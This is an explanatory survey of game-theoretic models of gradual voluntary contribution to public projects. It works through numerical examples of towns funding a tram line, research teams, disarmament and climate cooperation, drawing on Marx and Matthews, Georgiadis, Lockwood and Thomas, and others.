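Suppose the towns are building the first tram line, without the rail connection, and in every round each pays a fraction s of what it still owes. If a town owes R, skipping a round's payment saves it a net 0.4sR. If both towns pay, each still owes (1 − s)R, and it gains 0.2 from each later pair of matched units because it gets 1.2 and pays 1. With δ at 1, later rounds are worth 0.2(1 − s)R to each town. A town keeps paying if 0.4s ≤ 0.2(1 − s), so s can be at most a third.

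Each town then pays 16.7, 11.1, 7.4, 4.9 and so on. The towns have raised about 87 of the 100 after five rounds and a little over 99 after twelve. This is probably close enough for a tram line, and the abstract of *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* accordingly describes equilibria that "essentially complete the project".

Less patient towns have to go more slowly. The largest fraction becomes 1 − 2/(3δ), which is about 26 per cent when δ is 0.9 and zero when δ is two thirds. In general, cooperation without a jump requires q greater than 1. A project that is worth doing only because of the benefit at completion cannot get started this way.

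A game can be certain to end and still have no known last round. In one setting that Matthews describes, the game ends at a random date and payoffs are settled only then. The discount factor is then the probability of another round. If that probability is always nine in ten, each town can pay 26 per cent of what it still owes. If it is two in three or less, neither town pays anything.

The towns can get arbitrarily close to 100 only because every unit up to 100 is equally valuable. Matthews proves that players who discount the future never reach an efficient total if benefits change smoothly and each player's contributions always help the others. In one of Matthews's examples, three players each value a total of X at 2√X, and the efficient total is 9. As the total approaches 9, the joint benefit of another unit falls towards its cost. When a small amount is missing, the players' gain from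 withholding it is proportional to that amount, but the group's gain from contributing it is proportional only to the amount's square. Close to 9, the remaining group gain is therefore too small to deter players from withholding.

To find where contributions must stop, we replace λ in the ratio q with 1/√X, one player's marginal benefit at the current total X. Contributions cannot go past the total at which q falls to 1, which is 7.84 when δ is 0.9 and 8.88 when δ is 0.99. More patient players can get closer to 9, but they never reach it.

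### Patience and the time between rounds

With a jump of 4 and λ at 0.6, the tram line is less sensitive to impatience, but there is a limit.

| Discount factor per round | Each town's payments, in order | Value of the plan to each town at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5, 22.5, 15, 10 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 8.3, 18.2, 13.5, 10 | 11.5 |
| 0.8 | 13.6, 14.4, 12, 10 | 9.6 |
| 0.6 | 3.1, 5.9, 6.6, 7.3, 8.1, 9, 10 | 2.8 |
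| 0.5 | no timetable completes the line | – |

The last payment is always 10, because no rounds follow it. Impatience reduces the earlier payments. Below a discount factor of two thirds, q is less than 1 and the payments grow towards the end, as they did when λ was low. At 0.5, one town can pay a total of just under 40 at most, however many rounds there are, so the towns cannot raise 100. They can complete this project only if the discount factor is above about 0.53.

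The discount factor δ depends on how long a round lasts and how impatient the players are. Suppose that a benefit a year from now is worth half as much to a town as the same benefit today. With one payment a year, δ is 0.5 and the tram line fails. With a payment every three months, δ is 0.84 and the towns can complete the line in four rounds, nine months after they start. The plan is then worth 10.3 to each town. With monthly payments it is worth 12.5, and with weekly payments 13.6. The project still takes four rounds, so shorter intervals reduce the delay, and the value approaches the 14 that each town would get if both could pay 50 on the first day.

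Marx and Matthews also found that, in their general model, completion time in some equilibria shrinks to zero as rounds become shorter. So paying in steps doesn't have to be slow. A round only has to be long enough for each player to see whether the others have paid and to hold back its next payment if they haven't. If the towns publish accounts once a year, weekly payments don't help, because a town could miss 51 of them before anybody noticed.

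Matthews cautions that "patient", meaning a discount factor close to 1, should stand for short rounds and not for players who hardly discount time at all. If a finished stretch of track yields benefits every year forever, the total value of those benefits grows without limit as the discount rate approaches zero. Each town would then be willing to build the line alone, and the free-rider problem would disappear. The calculation above keeps λ and b fixed and changes only the interval.

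People do not always discount at a steady rate. Altınok and Yılmaz (2017), in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project under Time Inconsistency*, give Marx and Matthews's players a present bias, meaning that they discount everything in the future by an extra factor, β, on top of ordinary discounting. Such a player plans to be generous next month but, when next month comes, would rather put it off. Altınok and Yılmaz find that, in the fastest equilibria, players who are aware of their bias finish no later than comparable players without it. They explain that these players guard against their own future reluctance by contributing more in the early rounds.

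The "comparable" unbiased players have a steady discount factor chosen so that their weights over a given number of rounds add up to the same sum as the biased players' weights. For example, with three rounds, a β of 0.75 and no other discounting, the biased player gives the rounds weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.75, while the comparable unbiased player gives them about 1, 0.82 and 0.68. The biased player cares less about the second round but more about the third, so the result does not mean that people would contribute faster if they became more short-sighted and changed in no other way.

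### Why the players may still pay nothing

More rounds add better equilibria, but the bad equilibrium of the one-round game remains, however many rounds there are and however short they are. A town that expects the other to pay nothing will not build the whole tram line alone, so it pays nothing either.

Multiple rounds also allow many different timetables for completing the project. In the chip game, Duffy and colleagues list several symmetric timetables besides one chip per round, such as two chips, then one, then one, or three chips followed by one. Each has variants that start later. All the players prefer any of these to the group contributing nothing, but they have to settle on one, because a player who expects a slow timetable will look like a defector to players who expect a fast one. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not predict whether a group will complete the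 project or contribute nothing.

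## Does cooperation need the threat to stop paying for good?

Each town keeps to the timetable because it expects the other to stop contributing if it misses a payment. Suppose the timetable is 14, 16, 12 and 8 million, the rail connection is worth 4 million to each town, and one town skips its last payment. The two towns have then paid 92 of the tram line's 100 million. Paying the missing 8 million would bring either town 0.6 × 8 + 4 = 8.8 million, which is more than the payment. The threat that both towns will stop for good is therefore not credible if another round is always possible, as with the last million for the bridge.

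Marx and Matthews reply that the town that skipped its payment will finish the line. Both towns have a critical contribution of 10, so either would close a gap of 8 alone. The town that kept to the plan can stop paying because it expects the defector to finish, and the defector finishes because it expects nothing more from the other town. The defector gains nothing by skipping, since it still pays its 8 and the line opens a round late. The argument relies on the towns being alike, since a defector with a critical contribution of only 5 would not close the gap.

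Earlier in the timetable, the threat is credible without this argument. If a town skips its third payment, of 12 million, the project is 28 million short. A town that paid the whole 28 million alone would get back only 20.8 million, and one that paid part of it would get back 0.6 million for each million paid, so each town does better to stop if the other has stopped. The objection about nearly finished projects therefore applies only to the last 10 million.

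A harder problem is that the towns could talk to each other. With 28 missing, each would gain 6.8 if both paid half. Subgame perfection only requires that no player can gain by changing its strategy alone, so it allows a standstill that both towns would like to end. But if they expect to restart after a default, defaulting becomes attractive. A town that skipped the 12 and later paid half of the missing 28 would pay 44 in all and end up with 20 instead of 14. The stop-for-good punishment is therefore not what economists call renegotiation-proof, because after a default both towns would prefer to switch to a different equilibrium.

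### Contribution goals

Marx and Matthews also describe a more forgiving arrangement. The players set a series of goals for the total and make one player responsible for each. While the total is below the current goal, the responsible player pays whatever is missing and the others wait. When the total reaches the goal, another player becomes responsible for the next one, so a shortfall only delays the next goal.

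With two players, λ at 0.6 and δ close to 1, the goals stand at about 33, 56 and 70 per cent of the total, and later goals come ever closer to 100. For the tram line without its rail connection, the first four payments look like this (in millions):

| Goal | Responsible town | Payment | Net cost to that town | Its benefit from the other town's next payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | A | 33.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
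| 55.6 | B | 22.2 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 70.4 | A | 14.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 80.2 | B | 9.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Each town contributes just enough to offset the net cost of the other town's last contribution. If s is one payment and s′ the next, then (1 − λ)s = δλs′. Each payment is therefore (1 − λ)/(δλ) times the one before, or about two thirds here.

This mild penalty is enough because a town that defaults cannot pass its payment on to anyone else. Suppose the rest of the plan, including the payment now due, is worth W to the responsible town. The town gets W if it pays today and δW if it pays a round later, so it pays today if W is positive and is indifferent if W is zero. The other town does best to wait, because it expects the responsible town to pay.

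The largest possible steps divide the gains very unevenly. Town A eventually pays 60 million and receives benefits of 60 million, so it gains nothing, while B pays 40 million and gains 20 million. If each payment is 80 per cent of the one before instead of two thirds, A gains 4.4 million and B gains 15.6 million, but the towns then raise only 89 million over the first ten goals instead of 98 million.

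With the rail connection, the towns can finish the line with four goals, at about 27.5, 65, 90 and 100. Town A gains about 11.5 and B about 16.5. The timetable under the threat to stop for good also needed four rounds, but the milder penalty supports smaller steps. With three goals, the towns could raise at most 72.5 million, compared with 95 million in three rounds under the threat to stop for good.

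After a default, the towns have little to renegotiate, because the plan is to carry on. They don't have to remember who defaulted either, because they can tell whose turn it is from the total. The arrangement is therefore Markov-perfect, even though waiting for the responsible player works much like a punishment. A stubborn town might still hold out in the hope that the other will give in, though in equilibrium the other never does.

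Making one player responsible for each goal works better than sharing it. Suppose two towns are each supposed to pay 10 million towards a goal of 20 million, and one pays nothing. If behaviour depends only on the total contributed, the towns also split the missing 10 million, so the defaulter pays 5 million next time instead of 10. When δ is close to 1, it loses almost nothing from the delay, so defaulting is attractive. A town with sole responsibility would have to pay the whole 10 million itself.

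### When a higher total makes others pay less

Players usually share the work in models where behaviour depends only on the amount already raised or still needed. In the model from Fershtman and Nitzan's *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods*, as Dockner and Nishimura describe it in *Private Investment of a Public Project*, each player's benefit depends on the current stock of the public good, and the cost of contributing rises with the square of the contribution. Fershtman and Nitzan compared players who fix their contributions in advance with players who adjust them to the stock by a linear rule. They found that free riding was worse under the linear rule, because players contribute less when the stock is higher.

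This result depends on the linear rule. In a follow-up article, Wirl (1996) examined nonlinear rules for the same game and, according to Dockner and Nishimura, found equilibria that leave the players better off. Jaakkola and Wagener (2026), in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, note that the linear equilibrium gives the lowest payoff of all the continuous Markov-perfect equilibria in Wirl's setting. Economists have concentrated on the linear one because it is easy to solve. Other assumptions also lead to better results without punishment. According to the abstract of *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments* (2014), when players cannot take contributions back, the highest long-run stock approaches the efficient level as they become more patient.

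### When progress makes others work harder

If the benefit comes only at the end, progress has the opposite effect, as in the model of Georgiadis and Powell. Georgiadis (2014), in *Projects and Team Dynamics*, studies a team whose members work continuously and each receive a reward V on completion. Progress depends on their combined effort and on chance. If J is the value of the unfinished project to one member, the main equation is

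rJ = −c(a) + A × J′ + (σ²/2) × J″.

Here r is the discount rate, a is the member's own effort, c(a) is the cost of that effort and A is the team's total effort. J′ is the increase in J from one more unit of progress, and J″ is the rate at which J′ changes. The left-hand side is the return the member requires for waiting. The right-hand side is the gain from the team's progress, minus the member's cost of effort, plus the effect of random fluctuations of size σ. Members increase their effort until its marginal cost equals J′.

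J′ grows as the project nears completion. Members put in effort throughout the project but receive the reward only at the end, so the reward is worth more to them when the end is near.

Georgiadis, Lippman and Tang (2014), in *Project design with limited commitment and teams*, solve a version without chance, in which effort costs a²/2. If R is the amount of work still missing and n is the number of members, each member's effort is

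a = [r / (2n − 1)] × [√(2(2n − 1)V / r) − R],

or zero if this is negative. With two members, a reward of 60 each and r at 0.1 a year, the formula reduces to (60 − R)/30. On a project of 30 units, each member starts with an effort of 1 and ends with 2, and they finish after 10.4 years. If they maximized their joint payoff, each member's effort would rise from about 2 to 3.5, and they would finish in 5.7 years.

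The members work in this model because they are impatient. Georgiadis shows that if they did not discount the future, nobody would make any effort, because they would lose nothing by waiting. In the stepwise timetables, by contrast, members could take larger steps when they were more patient.

Members of a larger team have more reason to free ride, because a member who slacks now makes up only 1/n of the lost progress later. But they can also expect to finish sooner, which makes the reward worth more today and gives them more reason to work. Georgiadis calls these the free-riding and encouragement effects. The table uses the same formula to compare the two-person team with two teams of four. In the first team of four, each member still receives 60, while in the second, the members share the pair's total reward of 120. Each cell shows one member's effort, followed by the whole team's in brackets.

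| Work still missing | Two members, 60 each | Four members, 60 each | Four members, 30 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.33 (0.67) | 0.60 (2.38) | 0.21 (0.85) |
| 40 | 0.67 (1.33) | 0.74 (2.95) | 0.35 (1.42) |
| 20 | 1.33 (2.67) | 1.02 (4.09) | 0.64 (2.56) |
| 0 | 2.00 (4.00) | 1.31 (5.24) | 0.93 (3.70) |

When everyone receives 60, each member of the team of four works harder than each member of the pair while more than about 36 units remain. Closer to the end, each works less, although the four together still do more than the two. When the reward is shared, the four together do more than the pair only while more than about 31 units remain, and they do less near the end. Georgiadis finds that members always gain from expanding the team if each new member brings a separate benefit of the same size. If they share a fixed reward, the best team size increases with the length of the project.

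These results assume that the completion point is fixed. Georgiadis and colleagues show that a manager who cannot commit to a completion point has an incentive to extend the project as it progresses, because the team is working faster by then and additions cause less delay. The team foresees this and works less from the start. Georgiadis and colleagues mention reports that Steve Jobs kept changing the requirements while Apple was developing the first iPod.

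Members can still use threats to improve on this equilibrium without threatening to stop. Georgiadis argues that if they can observe each other's effort, they can sustain the efficient pace by threatening to return to the ordinary one. In the two-person example, the efficient pace is worth 19.3 to each member at the start, and the ordinary pace is worth 15. The threat is credible because the ordinary pace is itself an equilibrium, and the team would still complete the project if the threat were carried out. If effort is hidden and progress is partly random, Georgiadis expects that such threats would not help the team. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (2021) finds the same in a related model, where the only strongly symmetric equilibrium is a Markov equilibrium.

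### How others respond

The hopeful and gloomy results differ in whether paying more today raises or lowers what others pay tomorrow. Suppose the two towns maintain a riverside park, a tenth of which wears out each year, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. If a town pays for one more unit this year, it can save 0.9 units next year without leaving the park any smaller. It can save more if the larger park leads the other town to pay more, and less if the other town pays less. With n players, Dockner and Nishimura find that a player is willing to stop at a total X where

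u′(X) + (the change in the others' payments per extra unit) = r + β.

Here u′(X) is the player's own yearly benefit from one more unit, r is the interest rate and β is the rate of wear, so the right-hand side is 0.15 for the park. Suppose u′(X) is 0.3 − 0.002X. The table shows where one town would stop adding to the park, given the other town's response.

| Change in the other town's yearly payment per extra unit | Total at which a town stops |
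|---|---|
| −0.05 | 50 |
| 0 | 75 |
| +0.05 | 100 |
| +0.075 | 112.5 |

The last total is efficient because the two towns' combined benefit from another unit equals its cost of 0.15. A positive response of the right size can therefore remove the free-rider problem even if the towns don't remember who paid what.

Dockner and Nishimura construct an equilibrium with such responses for a public good that no player would pay for alone. Nobody contributes if the players can't see the total, but if they can, there is an equilibrium in which the efficient total is a possible resting point. Seeing the total therefore helps here, whereas it made matters worse under Fershtman and Nitzan's linear rule. But the others' responses leave each player indifferent between all possible contributions, so nobody has a positive reason to choose the right one. In the model, a small shortfall from the efficient total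 also grows each year by the rate of interest, so the players stay at that total only if they start there.

Jaakkola and Wagener find sturdier incentives in a climate model, where restraint is the contribution. Five identical powers benefit from emitting carbon and suffer from the accumulated stock. Each discounts the future harm from an extra tonne at a yearly rate of

ρ + δ − (N − 1)φ′,

where ρ is the ordinary discount rate, δ is now the rate at which carbon leaves the air, N is the number of powers and φ′ is the change in another power's emissions per extra tonne in the stock. If the others respond to more carbon by emitting less, φ′ is negative and each power gives less weight to the harm it causes. If they respond by emitting more, each has a stronger reason for restraint.

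With the paper's figures, the first two terms total 1.6 per cent a year. The equations imply that, under the linear rule, the other four powers together emit only about 1.2 kilograms less a year for each extra tonne, which raises the rate to about 1.7 per cent. Most of the loss in this equilibrium must therefore come from ordinary free riding rather than from the response to the stock. The linear equilibrium still achieves a little over half of the possible gain compared with ignoring the damage, while the best equilibria achieve between 80 and 100 per cent.

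In one of the better equilibria, the powers emit heavily until the stock reaches 0.6 trillion tonnes, then cut emissions sharply to keep it there. If anyone pushes the stock above that level, they all emit more, and the stock drifts towards 3.7 trillion tonnes. This resembles a stop-for-good punishment, except that it is triggered by the size of the stock, not by the record of who emitted what. It also has the same weakness, because from some starting points the powers would want to renegotiate each of the paper's equilibria, as Jaakkola and Wagener acknowledge.

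Jaakkola and Wagener suggest that governments might do better to agree on a sharp cut at a fixed limit than on gradual reductions, because the sharp cut creates better incentives. This need not conflict with the case for small steps, since the steps in the tram timetable also relied on a sharp response to any shortfall. The climate model leaves out the cost of changing course quickly, which they recognize could make such a cut difficult.

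Players may need no agreement when the reward comes only at completion, because progress encourages them anyway. But Georgiadis finds that if a project also gives its members increasing benefits before it is finished, their effort may rise at first and then fall as completion approaches, because they have less to gain from finishing.

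## What changes when partners are unequal or only the total is visible?

Two partners can value a finished project equally but differ in what they get from a half-finished one. Suppose a project costs 5 and is worth 4 to each of two towns, A and B. A benefits from each part as soon as it is finished, while B benefits only once the whole project is complete. Marx and Matthews use an example with these values to show that the outcome depends on the number of rounds in which the towns can contribute. With one round, the towns pay nothing. With any larger finite number, they complete the project, with A paying 1 and B paying 4. If there is no last round, they may again pay nothing.

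To see why, suppose there is no discounting and A's benefit builds up evenly, at 0.8 for each unit that either town pays. A has no completion jump, so its critical contribution is zero. B's whole benefit is a completion jump, so its critical contribution is 4. The two critical contributions total 4, which is 1 short of the cost, so the one-round project fails.

With two rounds, A will pay nothing in the last one, because each unit would cost it a net 0.2. B will close any gap up to 4, so in the first round A only has to cut the gap from 5 to 4. A pays 1 and gains 3, while B pays 4 and gains nothing. B would like to insist that A pay 2, but if A refused and paid only slightly more than 1, B would still do better to finish than to stop. Paying early doesn't help B either, because if B put in 0.5 in the first round, A would pay only the other 0.5 and B would still face a gap of 4.

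A has the stronger position because it can't gain by making the last payment, and B knows this. B's jump gets the project finished, but B loses its bargaining power. In the alternating game with a deadline, B was in the same position because the rules gave it the last turn. Here both towns may pay in every round, and B pays last because of the difference in their benefits. Iaryczower and colleagues give a similar reason for Compte and Jehiel's 2003 result on two partners with unequal valuations. The partner that values the project more can't credibly refuse to finish once the missing amount is below its valuation, so it pays last and pays its full valuation.

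Without a last round, B no longer has to give in. Suppose each town expects that whoever pays first will have to carry on. If A starts, B waits until only 0.9 is missing, so A would pay 4.1 for a benefit of 4. If B starts, A leaves the rest to B, which would pay 5 for a benefit of 4. Neither town therefore starts. B's waiting is reasonable if A is patient, because once A has reduced the gap to 4, A can pay another 3.1 and gain 3.2 in further benefits. The towns may still complete the project, but the theory no longer guarantees it.

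### Seeing only the total

Each of the two towns can work out the other's payments by subtracting its own from the total. With three or more players, they can't tell from the total who fell short. In their second example, Marx and Matthews show that this ignorance can sustain payments that would not be sustained if players could see each other's payments.

A case with three towns shows how this can happen. The project costs 10. Town A gets 0.6 from each unit that anyone pays and has no jump. B and C each get 4.5, but only on completion. B and C would together pay at most 9, so they need A. The towns plan to pay over two rounds:

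| | First round | Second round | Gain if everyone keeps to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose A skips its payment and everyone can see this. The total is then 6, and A will pay nothing in the last round. B and C can't both stop, because either would gain 0.5 by paying the remaining 4 alone. They finish the project between them, and A gets 6 instead of 4. B and C can foresee this, so the plan fails.

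If the towns see only the total and A defaults, B suspects A or C, because it knows that it paid its own share. If all three towns regard A as the least likely to default, B blames C and waits for C to make up the gap, while C blames B and waits for B. The total stays at 6 and A ends up with 3.6, so A does better to pay. B has no reason to default either. If B paid only part of its first instalment, C would wait for B to fill the gap, and B would pay 5 in all for a benefit of 4.5. If B paid nothing, the gap would be too large for it to fill, and it would gain nothing.

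This arrangement would be hard to rely on in practice. One conversation between B and C would end it, and a payment lost by accident would stop the project just as a deliberate default would. With open accounts, the towns could also avoid the problem if A paid its 2 first and B and C then paid 4 each. If A defaulted, the remaining 10 would be more than B and C together were willing to pay.

What the players need to see depends on what they are supposed to do after a shortfall:

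| Response to a shortfall | What players need to see |
|---|---|
| Everyone stops, and too much is missing for anyone to finish alone | The total |
| The player responsible for the current goal pays the rest | The total |
| Each of two players pays whatever it still owes | The total and its own payments |
| Each of three or more players pays whatever it still owes | Every player's payments |
| One of three or more players defaults near the end and has to finish alone | Usually every player's payments |

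Large groups can therefore threaten to stop contributing for good without tracking individuals, provided they apply the threat early enough. They need to track each member's contributions when the threat is that a particular player will have to make up the shortfall.

Players may cooperate even when they see only part of the record. *Efficient Public Good Provision Between and Within Groups* (2025) studies groups that contribute one after another, each seeing an incomplete sample of earlier contributions and unsure of its place in the order. Full cooperation is possible despite a fixed number of rounds. A group contributes as long as it has seen others contribute, hoping to influence the groups that follow. Uncertainty about position matters because a group that knew it was last would have nobody left to influence.

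### Partners who also choose the size of the project

So far the partners have taken the completion point as given. Bowen, Georgiadis and Lambert (2019), in *Collective Choice in Dynamic Public Good Provision*, let two unequal partners choose it. As in Georgiadis's model of teams, the partners work continuously and benefit only when the project is finished. Effort a costs a partner γa²/2, and a finished project of size Q brings that partner αQ, where α is the partner's stake. The partner with the lower ratio γ/α is the efficient one, because its effort costs less relative to its stake. Both partners' behaviour depends only on progress so far.

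For a project of any fixed size, the model has one equilibrium in which payoffs vary smoothly with progress. If the project is small enough, both partners work until they finish it. Otherwise, neither starts. The efficient partner works harder throughout and increases its effort faster. It also gets a smaller payoff relative to its stake because it bears so much more of the cost.

The efficient partner therefore wants a smaller project, and the gap between the partners' preferred sizes widens as they work. Near the end, the efficient partner does a growing share of the remaining work, so it wants to stop sooner than it originally planned. The inefficient partner does a shrinking share and wants to go on for longer. If the partners have equal ratios, they agree on the size and don't change their minds.

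Bowen and colleagues illustrate this with stakes of 0.5 each, γ of 0.5 for the efficient partner and 1 for the other, and a discount rate of 0.1. Their equations give the following sizes:

| | Efficient partner | Inefficient partner |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal size if it worked alone | 5 | 2.5 |
| Ideal size of the joint project at the start | 10.1 | 12.0 |
| Point at which it would choose to stop | 8.7 | 16.2 |

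The project size that maximizes the partners' joint payoff, as evaluated at the start, is about 11.2. At that size, the efficient partner works 1.7 times as hard as the inefficient one at first and 2.7 times as hard at the end. The efficient partner's payoff is 1.18, compared with 1.65 for the inefficient partner.

If the partners can make a binding decision, whoever has the right to choose sets the project's size immediately, at 10.1 or 12.0. If the decision must be unanimous, they agree on a size in between. Without binding decisions, an efficient partner in charge stops the project at 8.7. An inefficient partner in charge can't get 16.2, because it depends on the efficient partner's effort. Once the efficient partner stops working, the inefficient one declares the project finished, since it would have wanted only 2.5 on its own. Excluding equilibria that both partners would like to replace,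 the project ends somewhere between 10.1 and 12.0.

The range is the same if both partners must agree to end the project, because the efficient partner is always ready to end it first. If instead both must agree to continue, the efficient partner can stop at 8.7, as Bowen and colleagues point out in an earlier version of the study. Without binding decisions, the partners can reach the best size only if the inefficient one can block an early finish. Bowen and colleagues offer this as a reason why many international agreements require unanimity. Side payments would also let the partners reach the best size, under any of these rules.

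As evidence, Bowen and colleagues note that larger countries generally ratified the World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement earlier than smaller ones, and infer that the larger countries wanted to conclude it sooner. The pattern fits the model, but larger countries may have had more officials to prepare the legislation. Even when the ideal sizes are far apart, the disagreement can have little effect on the joint payoff. In the numerical example, stopping at 8.7 instead of 11.2 lowers it by only about 3 per cent.

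### Free riding within and between groups

Iaryczower and colleagues model two groups, with one randomly chosen member able to contribute in each period. The model almost always has exactly one equilibrium in which members of the same group behave alike.

Suppose two junior researchers each value a project at 65 and two seniors each value it at 60. Each group has an even chance of getting the next turn, and δ is 0.9. According to the model's formulas, a junior will finish the project alone if 20 or less is missing, but a senior will do so only if 7.7 or less is missing. If slightly more than 7.7 is missing, a senior contributes just enough to reduce the gap to 7.7 and leaves the rest to whoever moves next. These partial steps get smaller as the gap grows and stop once it exceeds 10.9. Between 10.9 and 20, seniors contribute nothing and wait for a junior to get a turn.

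The small steps and the inactivity have different causes. A senior contributes in steps because another senior may get the next turn. With only one senior, there would be no partial steps. The seniors stop altogether because the juniors are willing to finish. As the seniors take smaller steps, the juniors expect a longer delay and become willing to contribute even more, so the seniors can rely on them completely.

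A larger project breaks up into stages. When 20 is missing, the juniors expect to pay for the last stage, so the project's value to each of them has fallen from 65 to 45. The seniors expect only to wait, so its value to them is still 49. The seniors are now the keener group, and they pay for the stage before. That lowers the value to them in turn, so the juniors pay for the stage before that. The last five stages are as follows:

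| Amount missing at the start of the stage | Group that pays | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 61.4 | Juniors | 6.4 |
| 55.0 | Seniors | 8.6 |
| 46.4 | Juniors | 11.3 |
| 35.1 | Seniors | 15.1 |
| 20.0 | Juniors | 20.0 |

The groups take turns here although no rule requires it. Each stage takes two periods on average, because the waiting group gets half the turns. Stages further from completion are smaller, so expected delay grows faster than project size. The stages never add up to more than about 81, however many there are, although the four researchers together would gain 250.

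One group may pay for more stages than the other. With six juniors and two seniors, and each group still equally likely to get the next turn, the juniors would pay for four or five stages in a row before the seniors paid for one. A junior in a large group loses less when it is the group's turn to pay, because a colleague will probably bear the cost. Iaryczower and colleagues find that differences in how much the groups value the project affect only who takes responsibility at the end. In earlier stages, the pattern depends on group size and each group's chance of getting a turn.

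If all four researchers instead valued the project at 62.5, they could complete nothing larger than 62.5, compared with about 81 for the divided team. For a project of 60, this uniform team would need 24 periods, while the divided team would need 10 on average. Half the divided team's turns go unused, but its contributions are much larger than the small ones the uniform team makes every period.

The advantage is almost as large when the difference in valuation is tiny, so Iaryczower and colleagues suggest that a manager could split a uniform team into two groups by giving them slightly different rewards. The difference seems to matter mainly because people can use it to tell whose turn it is to take responsibility. In principle, a uniform team could divide itself arbitrarily and do just as well, but the researchers show that this arrangement fails if costs are even slightly convex. By the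 same formulas, the advantage also shrinks as teams grow, from 29 per cent for a team of four to 5 per cent for a team of twenty. If turns come in very quick succession, the groups stop alternating.

### Which inequalities help

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), in a passage quoted by Iaryczower and colleagues, that groups with very unequal members come closer to providing a collective good. These models support that view when the inequality determines who should contribute next. This happens when two groups of researchers value the project differently. It also happens when the two towns benefit at different times, as long as there is a last round, because A has a reason to start and B has a reason to finish. But the partner with the strongest reason to finish may then gain nothing, which could discourage it from joining if it had a choice.

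Partners with unequal costs of effort can still finish a project of fixed size, but they disagree about its size when that is still open. Unequal patience can cause long delays. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, finds that, in a variety of circumstances, patient funders invest all their money for long periods before spending any on the public good. Unequal group sizes can hurt too, because each member of a larger group has more colleagues to rely on.

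## What difference does it make that a step cannot be undone?

A town that has paid towards a bridge cannot get its money back, and some other kinds of cooperation are almost as hard to reverse. In *Monotone games with positive spillovers*, Gale (2001) calls a game monotone if players can raise their actions over time but never lower them. The action may be the money a player has paid so far, the number of weapons it has destroyed or the amount of pollution control it has installed. Such a game has positive spillovers if a player makes the others better off by raising its action.

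Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, point out that irreversibility has two opposite effects on cooperation. Suppose two rival countries have each destroyed weapons that would be very difficult to rebuild. Neither can cheat by bringing the weapons back, which makes it safer to disarm first. But neither can punish the other by rearming, so it can only refuse to disarm further.

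When steps cannot be undone, two players in a prisoners' dilemma cannot go straight to full cooperation. Each would do better to hold back while the other went ahead, because the other would then have nothing left to withhold. Lockwood and Thomas prove that if the players cooperate at all, their cooperation must keep rising toward a limit it never reaches. Otherwise some step would be the last, and a player would gain by skipping it.

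### A disarmament path

In Lockwood and Thomas's main numerical example, a player's payoff in each period is its partner's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own. Suppose the two countries measure cooperation in missiles destroyed. A country gains 1 point per period for each missile its rival has destroyed. It loses almost nothing by giving up its own first missiles, which are obsolete, but it loses a full point per period by giving up the hundredth. Their combined payoff is therefore highest when each destroys 100 missiles. Each country then gains 100 points per period and loses 50, for a net payoff of 50.

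With a discount factor of 0.8, the best equilibrium that treats both countries alike begins as follows.

| Period | Destroyed so far by each country | Newly destroyed | Payoff this period if both carry on | Payoff in this and every later period if a country stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 32.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
| 3 | 55.6 | 5.6 | 40.2 | 43.1 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 3.7 | 41.7 | 43.9 |
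| 5 | 62.0 | 2.7 | 42.8 | 44.4 |
| 10 | 68.9 | 0.9 | 45.2 | 45.8 |
| 20 | 73.6 | 0.3 | 46.5 | 46.7 |

In the third period, a country that stops at 50 missiles destroyed while its rival goes to 55.6 gets 43.1 points per period from then on, because the rival stops too. If it carries on, it gets 40.2 points in that period, but its payoff then rises towards 48. At a discount factor of 0.8, the two options are worth the same, and this holds in every period. The threat to stop is credible because a country never gains directly from destroying its own missiles. As with the two towns, though, both countries would want to renegotiate after a default.

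The totals approach 80 missiles but never pass it. Near a total of m, a country loses about m/100 points per period for each additional missile it destroys. The benefit from the rival's next step arrives a period later, so that step has to be about m/80 times as large as the country's own to make up for the loss. Steps can therefore shrink while the totals are below 80, but above 80 they would have to keep growing, and the countries would soon be destroying more missiles than is good for either.

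Lockwood and Thomas prove a general version of this result for payoffs that change smoothly. When both players cooperate slightly more, each loses from their own increase and gains from the other's. On the best path, cooperation approaches a level at which the ratio of this loss to this gain equals the discount factor. The ratio is 1 at the efficient level, so players who discount the future always fall short of it. In the missile example, a discount factor of 0.95 would raise the first step to 47.5 and the limit to 95.

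The countries take their largest step first, when they lose least by giving up each missile, whereas two strangers testing each other's good faith would probably start small. The models of irreversible steps discussed here assume that players know each other's motives, so learning whom to trust is not why they move gradually.

### Kinks and jumps

Players can get arbitrarily close to the efficient level if benefits rise in a straight line and then abruptly stop rising, as with the tram line without its rail connection. Lockwood and Thomas show that no equilibrium gives the two towns a higher joint payoff than the one in which each town pays the largest sustainable fraction of what it still owes in every round.

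A completion jump does not always help. Suppose each of two countries is cleaning up a river that flows into the other's territory. A full clean-up costs a country 0.5 per period. The neighbour's benefit rises towards 1 as the work nears completion, then jumps to 2 when the water becomes fit to drink. Lockwood and Thomas show that with these payoffs neither country ever finishes, however patient they are. Their best average payoff approaches 0.5 each, compared with 1.5 if both finished. The jump made the last payment for the bridge worthwhile because the paying town shared in the benefit, but here a country's last step benefits only its neighbour.

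### When one step leads others to follow

Irreversible steps help more when players want to join in once enough others have. *Dynamic coordination games* (Gale, 1995) studies players who can each make a single irreversible investment at any time. Each investor earns more per period when more players have invested.

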